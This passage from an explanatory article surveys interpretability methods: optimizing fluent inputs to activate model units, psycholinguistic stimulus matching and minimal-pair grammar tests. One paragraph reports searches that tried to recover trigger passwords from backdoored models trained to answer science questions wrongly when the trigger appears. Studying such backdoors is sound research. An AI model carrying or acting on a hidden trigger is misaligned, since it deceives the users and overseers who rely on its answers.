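| Corpus exemplars | 0.85 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |

The gap between the EPO methods and the exemplars is large, although a few features with ratios above 20 raise the averages. The gains from the new variants are less certain. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%.

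Two details make the advantage over exemplars less impressive. First, a cross-entropy of 9 is a loose limit for fluent text. It is almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured for short passages, though they used a different model, so the comparison is rough. Second, these figures are for the most active token only. When Graham and colleagues instead targeted the average activation over the whole text, EPO beat the exemplars on 67% of features, and EPO-Inpainting beat them on only half.

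Still, some of the texts corrected a wrong impression of what a feature responded to. The exemplars of one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1". Its Neuronpedia description was misleading, and the texts GPT-4o wrote after reading it hardly activated the feature.

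The stories show that a search can reach its target in an unintended way. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the task was to make the model predict "rash" instead of "sound". EPO replaced the middle sentence with a jumble containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which made "rash" likely in the medical sense. In eight of 20 sampled stories, it inserted the target word itself. Graham and colleagues could recognize these solutions as unintended because they knew what the word was supposed to mean in the story, but researchers couldn't do this for a feature whose meaning is unknown.

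The backdoor tasks show that searching by single swaps can fail when a trigger is several tokens long. Some of the models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens, probably because nothing guides the search until the whole phrase is in place. A unit that responds only to a particular combination of words could be just as hard to find.

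### Methods from 2026

ADAPT, an algorithm by Cardoso and colleagues, first builds texts token by token from the model's own predictions. It then alternates between gradient-guided swaps and swaps that are likely under the model, and keeps several groups of texts separate so that they don't all become versions of the same text. Across 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of them and than EPO on 79%.

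GCG also beat EPO on 63% of these features, although EPO won on 92% in ContextBench. The two results are compatible because Cardoso and colleagues judged the methods on activation alone and gave GCG six independent attempts, while ContextBench excluded most of GCG's texts for being too improbable.

Cardoso and colleagues also doubt that fluency is very useful for this purpose. Three raters saw an explanation of each feature, its exemplars and the texts from each method, and judged how clearly the texts showed the feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no noticeable difference, whereas higher activation correlated with clearer patterns (0.645). However, the raters already knew what to look for, and recognizing a known pattern in gibberish is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

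In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) avoided running a new search for each unit. They trained a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction and write text that activates it. They trained it first on pairs of directions and texts, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded text whose activations in the original model pointed in the desired direction.

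They tested it on activations from held-out passages, measuring the cosine similarity between each target activation and the one the generated text produced (1 means the same direction). A single generated text reached 0.80 on average and the best of 64 reached 0.87, while the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. Another language model assigned the generated texts slightly higher probability than the original passages. The generated texts also came much closer to the target than texts from GCG and EPO, which needed 82 and 280 times as much computing time. At least for this model and layer, text no longer has to be gibberish to produce high activation.

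Generated texts were better than corpus passages for identifying directions built from known concepts, but worse for describing sparse autoencoder features. For 334 directions that the researchers had built from texts with and without a known concept, a judge model picked the right concept out of ten in 96% of cases after reading eight generated texts, and in 61% after reading eight corpus passages. The generated texts activated 89% of 512 sparse autoencoder features, but descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the other passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages.

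De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts. The reward is highest for the one kind of text that fits a direction best, so eight texts for the same feature tend to resemble each other. Paulo and colleagues had similarly found that descriptions based on only the top exemplar passages were too narrow. Choosing the most varied of the generated texts did not close the gap.

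### What a maximizing input leaves open

Anyone with the model can confirm that a text strongly activates a unit by running the model on that text once, whereas a written description of the unit is much harder to check. But the text alone doesn't show which of its properties cause the activation.

A gradient search raises every property it can that has a positive weight in the weighted sum from the first section. The resulting text is likely to be confounded, because the properties that excite the unit appear in it together. Other properties may be there by accident, left over from the random starting text or kept because they make the text more fluent. Of the 14 texts that Thompson and colleagues list for the "for example" neuron, four contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign. The neuron may respond more strongly to examples in passages about quantities, or these tokens may have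 no effect on it.

What the text lacks can be more informative than what it contains. Suppose that all of a unit's exemplars are crime reports that mention weapons, and a search finds a strongly activating text about weapons with no crime in it. Then the unit doesn't need crime to activate. Cardoso and colleagues list separating properties that occur together in a corpus as one of the method's advantages. Finding such a text depends on luck, though, because the search doesn't favor leaving crime out if crime also raises the activation a little.

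Changing tokens is the direct way to find out which ones matter. Thompson and colleagues replaced the token at each position of a finished text with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. If every alternative causes a large drop, the unit depends on that exact token. If only some do, comparing them with the alternatives that don't gives a clue to the property involved. For neurons in early layers, the important tokens were mostly near the end of the text. Because the test swaps whole tokens, each replacement changes meaning, frequency and spelling at once.

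Small changes to a text can also affect many sparse autoencoder features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of active features by about 30%, but didn't switch the features they were tracking on or off. Single tokens chosen by gradient search could switch those features in many cases. It is therefore risky to conclude much when one optimized text activates a feature and a slightly different text does not.

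The unit also may not do the same thing on ordinary text. The "for example" neuron reached an activation of 10 on texts that nobody would write, and below 5 it responded to many things unrelated to examples. To learn its usual role, a researcher has to study natural passages, including those with moderate activations.

### Sentences on which two models disagree

All the searches described so far raise the activation of the unit under study. Researchers can also search for texts on which two hypotheses make different predictions. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, using language models as the competing hypotheses about how people judge sentences.

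Golan and colleagues compared how well nine models, from tables of word-pair frequencies to transformers such as GPT-2, predict which of two sentences people think they are more likely to encounter. With random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. The researchers therefore searched for *controversial* pairs, in which two models give the higher probability to different sentences.

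Some of the pairs came from a corpus. For the rest, they took a natural sentence n and changed its words to solve

**minimize log p(s | A), subject to log p(s | B) ≥ log p(n | B)**

The algorithm changes a sentence to make it as improbable as possible for model A while keeping it at least as probable as the original for model B. It picks one of the eight word positions, searches a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the best replacement that meets this constraint, then moves to another position. It stops when eight attempts in a row fail to find a better word. For the slower models, it tests only the most promising words. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works when the model is a frequency table.

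Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability and another transformer, ELECTRA, did not. Running the search again with the models' roles reversed produced the other half of the pair, "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

One hundred native English speakers then chose between the sentences in each pair, in ten groups that each saw different pairs. On the synthetic pairs, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA predicted people's choices significantly better than the other six models. The three weakest models predicted far fewer than 50% of the choices correctly. Every model except GPT-2 was significantly worse than a prediction based on the choices of the other people in the group.

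The scores on these pairs are relative because the two models in a pair always disagree. Each human choice counts for one model and against the other, so the average over all nine models has to be 50%. A score of 30% means that people usually agreed with the other model in the pair. It doesn't show how well the model would do on everyday sentences. On random pairs, even the table of word-pair frequencies did quite well.

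Golan and colleagues also had people choose between the natural sentences and their altered versions. Each model predicted these choices worse than chance when the search had kept the altered sentence at least as probable as the original under that model, because people generally preferred the original. The same problem could affect EPO and related methods, which use a model's probabilities to keep their texts fluent. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency on a sample of their texts, but a search that optimizes against such a measure can find sentences that score well and still seem wrong to people. The models in Golan's experiment are old, and newer ones may be less susceptible to this problem.

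The same approach could be adapted to rival accounts of a single unit. Suppose one researcher thinks that a unit responds to weapons and another thinks that it responds to crime reports. Each account needs a predictor h(t) that gives the expected activation for any text, such as a language model that reads the description and makes a guess. A search could then maximize

**h₁(t) − h₂(t) − λ × C(t)**

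to find fluent texts that should activate the unit if it responds to weapons but not if it responds to crime reports, and then reverse the roles. It might well arrive at the sword catalogue and the report on embezzlement. Since the unit's own activation plays no part in the search, running the model on these texts afterwards would be a real test of both accounts.

The search could exploit mistakes in the predictors. For example, it could find a text that the weapons predictor scores highly although no reader would see a weapon in it, so people or a separate model would have to check the texts before anyone measured the unit. Even a clear result would only favor one account over the other. If the unit responds to a threatening tone, the result might favor the weapons account only because the texts about weapons happened to sound more threatening.

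## How psycholinguists build and match language materials

Psycholinguists have separated variables that occur together in language since long before language models existed, mostly by choosing or writing the texts themselves. This gets harder as the field learns more, because researchers must control each variable found to affect readers in all later experiments. Cutler (1981), in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, complained of the "continual discovery of new confounds", predicted that psycholinguists would "literally be lost for words", and asked whether anyone would still be able to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990.

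One of her examples was word frequency, which researchers had to match both for the exact form, such as "says", and for all forms of the verb combined. Guasch, Haro and Boada (2017), in *Clustering words to match conditions*, add several variables related to frequency, including how familiar a word feels, the age at which people learn it, and how common its two- and three-letter sequences are. The list is still growing, and *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks* (2023) mentions newly discovered emotional dimensions of words that affect behavior about as much as the well-known ones do.

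The supply of usable words shrinks quickly as psycholinguists add controls. If each control rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten controls reduce a pool of 20,000 words to about 20. Psycholinguists still ran experiments after 1990, with the help of large databases and matching software.

### Changing an item and choosing items

A researcher can *manipulate* an item, using it in both conditions with one change, or *select* different items that already differ on the target variable. A textbook by Stowe and Kaan (2006), *Developing an Experiment*, illustrates both with one set of sentences. In "The painter finished the walls and the ceiling was almost done", a reader may at first think that the painter finished the ceiling too. Adding a comma after "walls" discourages this reading without changing any words. Replacing "ceiling" with "plumber" also discourages it, because a plumber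 isn't something a painter would finish, but the researcher has now selected a second noun. Both nouns have seven letters, but they differ in frequency, meaning and other properties.

In the weighted sum from the first section, manipulation makes the difference zero for every property it doesn't change, including properties nobody has thought of. Selection does this only for the properties the researcher matches.

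A semantic priming study can easily shift from comparing responses to the same word to comparing responses to different words. People recognize "pepper" faster after "salt" than after an unrelated word such as "head". Researchers can present "pepper" after both words (to different people), so its length and frequency cannot explain the difference. But if they want to test whether priming is stronger for words that people associate with each other, such as "mouse" and "cheese", than for words that are only similar in meaning, such as "mouse" and "gerbil", the targets differ. Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2007) note in *Predicting semantic priming at the item level* that strong associates tend to be more frequent words, and that infrequent words show more priming. Word frequency therefore confounds this second comparison.

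Researchers' own knowledge can also bias which words they select. Hutchison and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Kenneth Forster, a psycholinguist, showed experts on word recognition pairs of words with the same frequency and length. The experts accurately guessed which word people would recognize faster, so they evidently had a sense of something else that affects recognition. A researcher who expects people to recognize abstract words slowly could therefore fill the abstract condition with slow words without meaning to, and the table of matched variables would still show the conditions as well matched.

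### Norms

To match words on a variable, a researcher needs that variable's value for every candidate word. Psycholinguists publish such values and call them norms. Norms for length and frequency come from counting, while others come from asking people. In the norms for concreteness, at least 25 people rated each of about 37,000 English words on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). People have also rated words for emotional tone, how easily they bring an image to mind, and how funny they are.

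Raw frequency is a poor scale for matching words. Stowe and Kaan give counts from a corpus of 17.9 million words, in which "beaker" occurs 33 times, "basket" 428 times, "woman" 15,241 times and "child" 19,389 times. "Woman" and "child" are ten times as far apart as "beaker" and "basket", yet few readers would notice that "child" is more common than "woman". Researchers therefore use logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. "Basket" is 13 times as frequent as "beaker", a difference of 1.1 on a base-10 scale, while "child" and "woman" differ by only 0.1. The popular Zipf scale is the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words.

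Norms depend on their source. In a corpus of formal written English, "puppet" looks rare next to "justice", although both words feel ordinary. Sets of norms also differ in how many words they cover. One set of familiarity ratings has only 2,311 words, and a researcher who needs several sets can use only the words that appear in all of them.

### Matching pairs and matching distributions

Researchers can use norms to match words across conditions in two ways. Item-by-item matching pairs each word in one condition with a word in the other that has nearly the same values. Distribution-wide matching requires only that the two sets be similar overall.

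Distribution-wide matching keeps more items than item-by-item matching, because a word that is too frequent can make up for one that is too rare. But two sets can have the same average and still be poorly matched. Boland, Bunder and Heathcote, in *Picking Items for Experimental Sets*, give the example of two sets of 15 words that both average three letters. One has three words of each length from one to five letters, and the other has only three-letter words. Comparing standard deviations would catch this difference, and comparing the full distributions would catch subtler ones. Taylor's *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) compares full distributions, using photographs of faces instead of words. A program draws 20,000 random samples of 50 male and 50 female faces, measures how much the male and female distributions of age and face width overlap, and keeps the sample with the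 best overlap. That sample's overlap was 0.91 for age and 0.84 for face width, where 1 would mean identical distributions.

Item-by-item matching is stricter than matching distributions, because if the pairs are close, the distributions will be close too. It also gives researchers pairs they can compare directly.

### How matching software works

Most researchers used to match words by hand, moving them in and out of a spreadsheet until the averages agreed. Software is faster, and because it selects words using a random number generator, it leaves less room for the bias that Forster found.

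LexOPS, a free package for the statistics language R, does item-by-item matching. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), in *LexOPS*, describe three commands:

1. *Split* defines the conditions, for example concreteness from 1 to 2 for abstract words and from 4 to 5 for concrete ones.
2. *Control* names the variables to match and how far partners may differ, for example no difference in length and at most 0.2 on the Zipf scale. A difference of 0.2 means that one word is up to 1.6 times as frequent as the other.
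3. *Generate* picks a random word from one condition and lists all the unused words in the other condition that are within the limits. It picks one of these at random and stores the pair. If there are none, it discards the first word and tries another. The conditions take turns at supplying the first word, until there are enough pairs or no more can be found.

The following pool has five words of each kind. All ten are clearly concrete or clearly abstract, and the frequencies are invented.

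| Concrete word | Letters | Zipf | Abstract word | Letters | Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 5 | 5.2 | truth | 5 | 5.1 |
| spoon | 5 | 4.1 | mercy | 5 | 4.2 |
| ladder | 6 | 3.9 | virtue | 6 | 3.9 |
| candle | 6 | 4.0 | belief | 6 | 4.4 |
| bottle | 6 | 4.7 | hope | 4 | 5.5 |

Before matching, the concrete words average 5.6 letters and a Zipf value of 4.38, and the abstract words average 5.2 letters and 4.62. Under the limits above, "table" can pair only with "truth", and "spoon" only with "mercy". "Virtue" could pair with "ladder" or "candle", so the program picks one at random, say "ladder". "Belief" has no partner because the closest concrete word of the same length, "bottle", differs by 0.3 in Zipf value. "Hope" has none because no concrete word has four letters. The three remaining pairs average 5.33 letters and a Zipf value of 4.40 in both conditions.

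The two sets match exactly on both variables but still have an obvious confound. "Truth", "mercy" and "virtue" are typical of sermons, while "table", "spoon" and "ladder" name household objects, so a language model unit that responds to religious text would separate the six words just as well as one that responds to abstractness.

SOS, a program by Armstrong, Watson and Plaut (2012), *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli*, treats matching as an optimization problem. The researcher sets hard constraints, which every item must satisfy, and soft constraints, which the program satisfies as well as it can. Boland and colleagues give the penalty for matching two sets A and B as a whole. Added up over the variables v, the cost is

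**cost = Σᵥ wᵥ |M(Aᵥ) − M(Bᵥ)|ᵖ**

Here M is the mean or standard deviation of a variable in a set, wᵥ is the weight the researcher gives that variable, and the power p, often 2, makes large differences count more. SOS can also penalize differences between paired items.

Suppose we want four words per condition from the same pool, with M as the mean, p = 2 and both weights equal to 1. (In practice, researchers would first put the variables on a common scale.) The program starts from a random choice, such as "table", "spoon", "ladder" and "candle" against "truth", "mercy", "belief" and "hope". The two sets average 5.5 and 5.0 letters, and 4.3 and 4.8 on the Zipf frequency scale, so the cost function equals 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The program then tries random swaps. Replacing "hope" with "virtue" makes the average lengths equal and reduces the difference in frequency to 0.1, which lowers the cost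 function to 0.01. Replacing "candle" with "bottle" lowers it further, to about 0.006. This selection has four words per condition instead of three because "bottle" and "belief" no longer have to match each other.

A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck at a selection that no single swap improves, as EPO can when it changes one token at a time. SOS avoids this with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a swap that makes the match worse. In the usual form of the method, the probability of accepting a swap that raises the cost by Δ is

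**P = e^(−Δ/T)**

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Bringing "hope" back in place of "virtue" would now raise the cost by about 0.35. At a temperature of 1, the program would accept this swap 70% of the time, and at a temperature of 0.1 only 3% of the time. The search therefore wanders widely at first and settles down later.

It isn't guaranteed to find the best selection. *New metaheuristic approaches for optimal stimuli selection* (Niemensivu, 2024) compared simulated annealing with two newer searches. One found better matches but became very slow on a large dataset, the other was fastest but matched worst, and annealing was a good compromise. For most experiments, the program's choice is good enough. Taylor and colleagues used LexOPS to generate new word sets of the same size for four published experiments with carefully matched words. The new sets matched at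 least as closely as the originals on every variable.

Software also makes it easy to repeat an experiment with different words. If researchers publish their LexOPS commands, others can recreate the same list, or change the random seed to generate a new list with the same design.

### Testing new sentences on people

Databases of norms don't cover newly written sentences, so researchers collect their own ratings. In an example from Stowe and Kaan, an experimenter wants to compare nouns and verbs at the end of a sentence and writes "John ate the bananas and apples" and "John ate the bananas and sneezed". People might respond more slowly to the second sentence because it describes a less plausible event, not because it ends in a verb. To control for this, researchers run a rating test, in which a separate group of people scores each sentence for plausibility. They write more sentences than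 they need, drop the ones with low or inconsistent ratings, and match the rest across conditions.

A completion test measures how predictable a word is. People read the beginning of a sentence, such as "She spread the warm bread with", and continue it in writing. The share who write a given word next is its cloze probability. If 90 of 100 people write "butter", its cloze probability is 0.9, which corresponds to a surprisal of 0.15 bits. The test is much less precise for unlikely words. If nobody writes "socks" or "ghee", both score zero, although "socks" is absurd and "ghee" is merely unusual. A language model assigns both words a probability, so surprisal can rank them.

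### Latin squares and fillers

If a sentence comes in several versions that differ in one respect, the ideal comparison uses all of them. But people who read every version will remember the sentence, get bored and start to guess what the experiment is about. Repeating single words is also a problem, because people can remember words from an experiment for months.

The solution is a Latin square, which spreads the versions over several lists. Each participant reads one list. With four sentences, each in versions a to d, the lists look like this:

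| Sentence | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | a | b | c | d |
| Hairdresser | b | c | d | a |
| Janitor | c | d | a | b |
| Lady | d | a | b | c |

Every list contains each sentence once and each version once, so nobody sees the same sentence twice. If 28 people take part, seven read each list, and every version of every sentence gets seven readers. Across the whole experiment, each sentence serves as its own control. Real experiments use more sentences, in multiples of the number of versions.

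Each participant still sees different sentences in different conditions. If the painter sentence is odd, it slows readers of the first list on version a and readers of the second list on version b. This doesn't favor any version overall, but it adds noise, so Stowe and Kaan recommend matching the groups of sentences that rotate together.

Participants may also notice that every sentence has the same structure. Researchers therefore mix in fillers, which are unrelated sentences that hide the purpose of the experiment. A rule of thumb is two fillers for every experimental sentence.

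### Why a non-significant difference does not show a match

Once the items are ready, many researchers run a significance test on each control variable and report that the conditions "did not differ in frequency (p > 0.05)". Stowe and Kaan recommend this check, with a stricter limit of 0.2, and the matching procedure of Guasch and colleagues ends with such a test. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, argue that testing for matched conditions this way makes no sense. They looked at articles from 2011 to 2013 in *Brain & Language*, a leading journal. Of the 86 that reported known properties of their items or participants, 58 included such tests, and in 47 of those the researchers took a non-significant result to mean that the groups were matched.

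An experimenter matching abstract and concrete words on frequency needs to know whether the chosen sets differ, and can find out by comparing their averages. If the averages are 4.4 and 4.9, the sets differ by 0.5, whatever the p-value. A significance test doesn't help here because it treats the sets as samples and draws a conclusion about abstract and concrete words in general.

The test is also a poor measure of the size of the difference, because its result depends on the number of items. With 20 words per condition, a t-test is non-significant at the 0.05 level whenever the means differ by less than about 0.64 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 on the Zipf scale, one set could be four times as frequent as the other and still pass. Under the stricter limit of 0.2, it could be two and a half times as frequent. With 10,000 texts per condition, which is easy to arrange for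 a language model, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, or only 7% in frequency, would fail.

The test can also lead researchers to throw away usable materials. Sassenhagen and Alday simulated experiments with 20 items per condition, a large real effect of the target variable, and a control variable that had a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome. When the conditions differed by one standard deviation on the control variable, testing the items would have led researchers to unnecessarily reject more than 60% of the experiments as confounded. When the conditions differed by two standard deviations, they would have rejected 75%. These differences are large, and a careful researcher would look for better items anyway. But testing the items does not show whether the mismatch produced the result, which researchers can estimate directly.

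The direct way is to put the control variable into the statistical model of the results. For a unit's activation on item i, this could be

**activationᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × targetᵢ + b₂ × frequencyᵢ + errorᵢ**

The regression estimates all the coefficients together, so b₁ is the effect of the target among items of equal frequency. This only works if the effect of frequency is roughly linear, as assumed here, and the norms measure frequency well. If the norms are noisy, the regression removes only part of the confound, and b₁ includes some of the rest.

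Correlation between the target and control variables also makes the estimate of b₁ less precise. If the correlation is r, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9, researchers need about five times as many items for the same precision. Matching brings r close to zero, so Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching as well as is reasonable and still including the control variables in the analysis. They also recommend reporting the means and standard deviations and using more items.

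### Unusual words and small sets

Well-matched word sets can still give the wrong answer, because they are small and their words may be unusual. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) tested how much the result depends on which matched words a researcher chooses. They had data on how well people recognized 1,081 spoken words in background noise. They also had each word's frequency, its number of "competitors" (words that differ from it by one sound, as "bar" and "core" differ from "car") and its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its competitors that also differ from each other by one sound).

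Earlier experiments, each with one pair of matched sets, had found effects of all three. Liben-Nowell and colleagues had a program draw 5,000 pairs of sets for each variable. Each set had 50 words, and the sets for the number of competitors matched on frequency, while those for the clustering coefficient matched on both other variables. They then ran a t-test on each pair:

| Variable | Pairs of sets with a significant effect | Effect in all 1,081 words |
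|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 72.6% | yes |
| Number of competitors | 53.8% | yes |
| Clustering coefficient | 2.1% | none found |

A researcher who used only one pair of word sets would have missed the real effect of competitors nearly half the time. Of the few significant results for the clustering coefficient, 64 were positive and 41 were negative, so the published effect may have been due to the particular words chosen. When the program used the recognition scores to choose words, it could find matched sets that showed a strong positive effect and others that showed a strong negative one, for all three variables.

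Researchers miss some real effects because they split a continuous variable into "low" and "high". On the same selections of words, a t-test comparing the two groups missed real effects two to three times as often as a regression that used the exact values. Liben-Nowell and colleagues therefore recommend larger sets, a full range of values and statistical control. Researchers can also treat items as a random factor, meaning a sample from the words they might have used.

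Matching can make the items unusual as well as few. Concreteness and imageability are so closely correlated that a researcher who matches concrete and abstract words on imageability has to use abstract words that are unusually easy to picture and concrete words that are unusually hard to picture. Results from such words may not hold for ordinary ones. Choosing only extreme values of the target variable causes another problem. In a list of only very common and very rare words, participants may start to notice frequency, which they would hardly notice in a normal text.

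### Matching on a consequence of the target

Researchers should not match stimuli on variables that are effects of the property being tested. For example, a unit might encode whether a word fits the meaning of its sentence. To test this, a researcher could compare "She spread the warm bread with socks" with "She spread the warm bread with butter." "Socks" has a much higher surprisal than "butter" because it doesn't fit, so the two sentences should not be matched on surprisal.

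Suppose that a word has 8 more bits of surprisal when it doesn't fit, and that the unit's activation rises by 0.1 for every bit and depends on nothing else. The unmatched comparison gives a difference of 0.8. Matching on surprisal removes this difference, so the researcher concludes that fit doesn't affect the unit, even though every word that doesn't fit raises the unit's activation through the added surprisal.

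The matching also introduces a new confound, word frequency. To find a word that fits the bread and is as surprising as "socks", the researcher has to use a rare word such as "ghee", whereas "socks" is common. If the unit also rose by 0.3 for rare words, it would come out 0.3 *lower* for the words that don't fit, the opposite of the true effect.

Researchers should leave surprisal unmatched if they want to know whether a unit responds to poor fit at all. They need to control for surprisal if they want to know whether the unit responds to poor fit beyond what surprisal explains, and both conditions should then preferably include a range of common and rare words. Reporting both comparisons would be more informative than reporting either alone. Matching the surprisal of words after the measured position needs particular care, because the unit may help determine the model's predictions for those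 words, and matching would then remove part of the unit's effect.

### Controls for a language model

Many of these procedures deal with human memory and patience. A language model that processes each item in a separate run carries nothing over from the last one. Its weights stay the same, so it doesn't tire, improve with practice or work out what the experiment is about. It can process all four versions of the painter sentence, and the researcher can compare them directly without lists or fillers. Other controls apply to models in an altered form:

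| Control for people | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Fatigue, practice, repetition | None if each item has its own run |
| Length in letters or syllables | Number of tokens |
| Position of the word in the sentence | Position of the token in the whole prompt |
| Frequency in books or film subtitles | Frequency in the training data |
| Instructions and screen layout | Prompt format, including spaces, line breaks and any chat template |

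The exemption in the first row doesn't apply when several items share a prompt, such as a numbered list of sentences for the model to judge. The model can then attend to earlier items while processing later ones, so order and repetition matter again. Rotating the versions across several prompts, as in a Latin square, would balance these effects.

Researchers need to check token counts with the model's own tokenizer. "Spoon" and "mercy" both have five letters, but one might be a single token and the other two, and the same word can split differently at the start of a text and after a space. Published frequency norms approximate how often words appear in the training data, but they do so poorly for words that are common on the web and rare in conversation, such as "login". If the training data are public, researchers can count the words directly.

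Forster's problem, that researchers can pick items they expect to work, is worse with language models. A psycholinguist has to guess how people will respond to a word or run an experiment to find out, whereas an interpretability researcher can measure a unit's response to every candidate word in seconds and keep the words that give the desired result. Liben-Nowell and colleagues produced their sets with opposite effects in the same way, by looking at responses before choosing items. It is safer to fix the design first, let a program choose the items at random, and use a new set to test any hypothesis that came from looking at activations.

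### Controlled or natural materials

Neuroscientists who study language disagree about whether to use designed materials. The traditional approach compares the brain's responses to matched conditions. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard used it in 1980 to get one of the field's best-known results. They found that a word that doesn't fit, like "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks," causes a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after it appears. Other researchers have people listen to stories for hours in a brain scanner, then use regression to estimate how activity in each part of the brain depends on many properties of the words at once.

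Those who favor stories object that people rarely read a hundred unrelated sentences in a row, so the results may reflect that unusual situation. There is good evidence that the makeup of a list matters. Hutchison and colleagues describe an experiment in which "lion" stopped speeding up recognition of "stripes", a word related to it only through "tiger", when the list also contained directly related pairs such as "salt" and "pepper". Stories also build up context over many minutes, which single sentences can't do, and they cover the whole range of a variable instead of two extremes. Researchers can also use one recording to study questions that nobody had in mind when making it, whereas a set of matched sentences is often useful for only one question.

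The argument for controlled materials is that natural language rarely separates the variables of interest. In a story, unexpected words also tend to be rarer and longer, and a regression can separate these properties only if the researcher has measured them all and chosen the right form for their effects. Recording for more hours makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove a confound that the regression omits. A story may also lack the case that would decide the question, such as an anomalous sentence about spreading socks on bread. Stowe and Kaan hold that brain imaging needs tightly matched conditions, like any other experiment.

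Very large experiments on single words partly solve the problems of small matched sets. The English Lexicon Project, which Hutchison and colleagues describe, collected response times from more than 1,200 people for 40,481 words. Researchers can run regressions on thousands of these words instead of picking a few dozen matched ones. This deals with the bias in choosing words and the small number of items, but the analysis can still leave out relevant variables, and the words still appear without sentence context.

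Much of the dispute is about how to use limited time with participants, and scanning cost $400 to $800 an hour when Stowe and Kaan wrote. Interpretability researchers don't have to choose, because they can test the same unit on both a large corpus and a designed set in an afternoon. If the unit responds to weapons in the corpus but not in the matched sentences, the researcher should suspect a confound in the corpus, and also check whether the matched sentences are so strange that the model processes them differently.

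## Evidence from minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one property and as little else as possible, such as the sentence about the painter with and without its comma. Linguists have written many minimal pairs to study grammar, because changing one word is often enough to make a sentence ungrammatical. AI researchers first used such pairs to test what language models predict, and more recently to look for the units involved in those predictions.

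### Agreement and attractors

The best-studied case is subject-verb agreement, as in the grammatical "The cats sleep" and the ungrammatical "The cats sleeps". The two sentences have the same topic and tone and almost the same length, so this pair avoids most of the problems of comparing "gun" with "spatula".

A minimal pair can still have a confound. A unit that is more active on "The cats sleeps" than on "The cats sleep" might respond to the grammatical error or to any verb ending in "-s". Researchers can separate the two by adding the pair "The cat sleep" and "The cat sleeps", where the grammatical sentence has the ending. If the error raises the unit's activation by w and the ending raises it by u, activation is higher on the ungrammatical sentence by w + u in the first pair and by w − u in the second. The average of these differences is w.

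A model could choose the right verb in all four sentences by making it agree with the nearest noun. To rule this out, researchers place an attractor, a noun of the other number, between the subject and the verb. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", whose ungrammatical partner ends in "donates". The subject is "guests", but a model that used the nearest noun, "waiter", would choose "donates".

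Attractors also help distinguish what individual units track. In "The guests donate", a unit that tracks the subject's number behaves like one that tracks the number of the latest noun. After "The guests who conceal every waiter", the subject-tracking unit should still indicate a plural, while the other should have switched to singular. The added clause also lengthens the sentence and separates the verb from its subject, so a fair comparison is with a sentence like "The guests who conceal the waiters donate", which has the same structure but no conflict in number.

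### Comparing sentence probabilities

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg pioneered the use of such pairs to test language models in 2016. In the usual version of the test, researchers score each sentence by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

**score(s) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)**

The model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) explains that the test needs pairs because the scores of two minimally different sentences are directly comparable, whereas a single sentence's score, without some correction, is weak evidence of whether it is grammatical.

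The most widely used collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. It has 67 paradigms, each testing one contrast, such as agreement across a relative clause. A program filled in templates to create 1,000 pairs for each paradigm. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, uses BLiMP to test grammar. Linguists have since built similar collections for Russian, Chinese and many other languages.

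Critics object that probability and grammaticality are different things. A grammatical sentence can be very improbable because hardly anyone would want to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out when the comparison is valid all the same. They treat each sentence as the result of someone choosing a message m and then expressing it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

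**P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)**

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Suppose that people make errors with a small probability ε, and that there are K possible errors in a sentence. If the two sentences in a pair express the same message and one of them contains a single error, their probabilities are roughly

**P(grammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)**

**P(ungrammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)**

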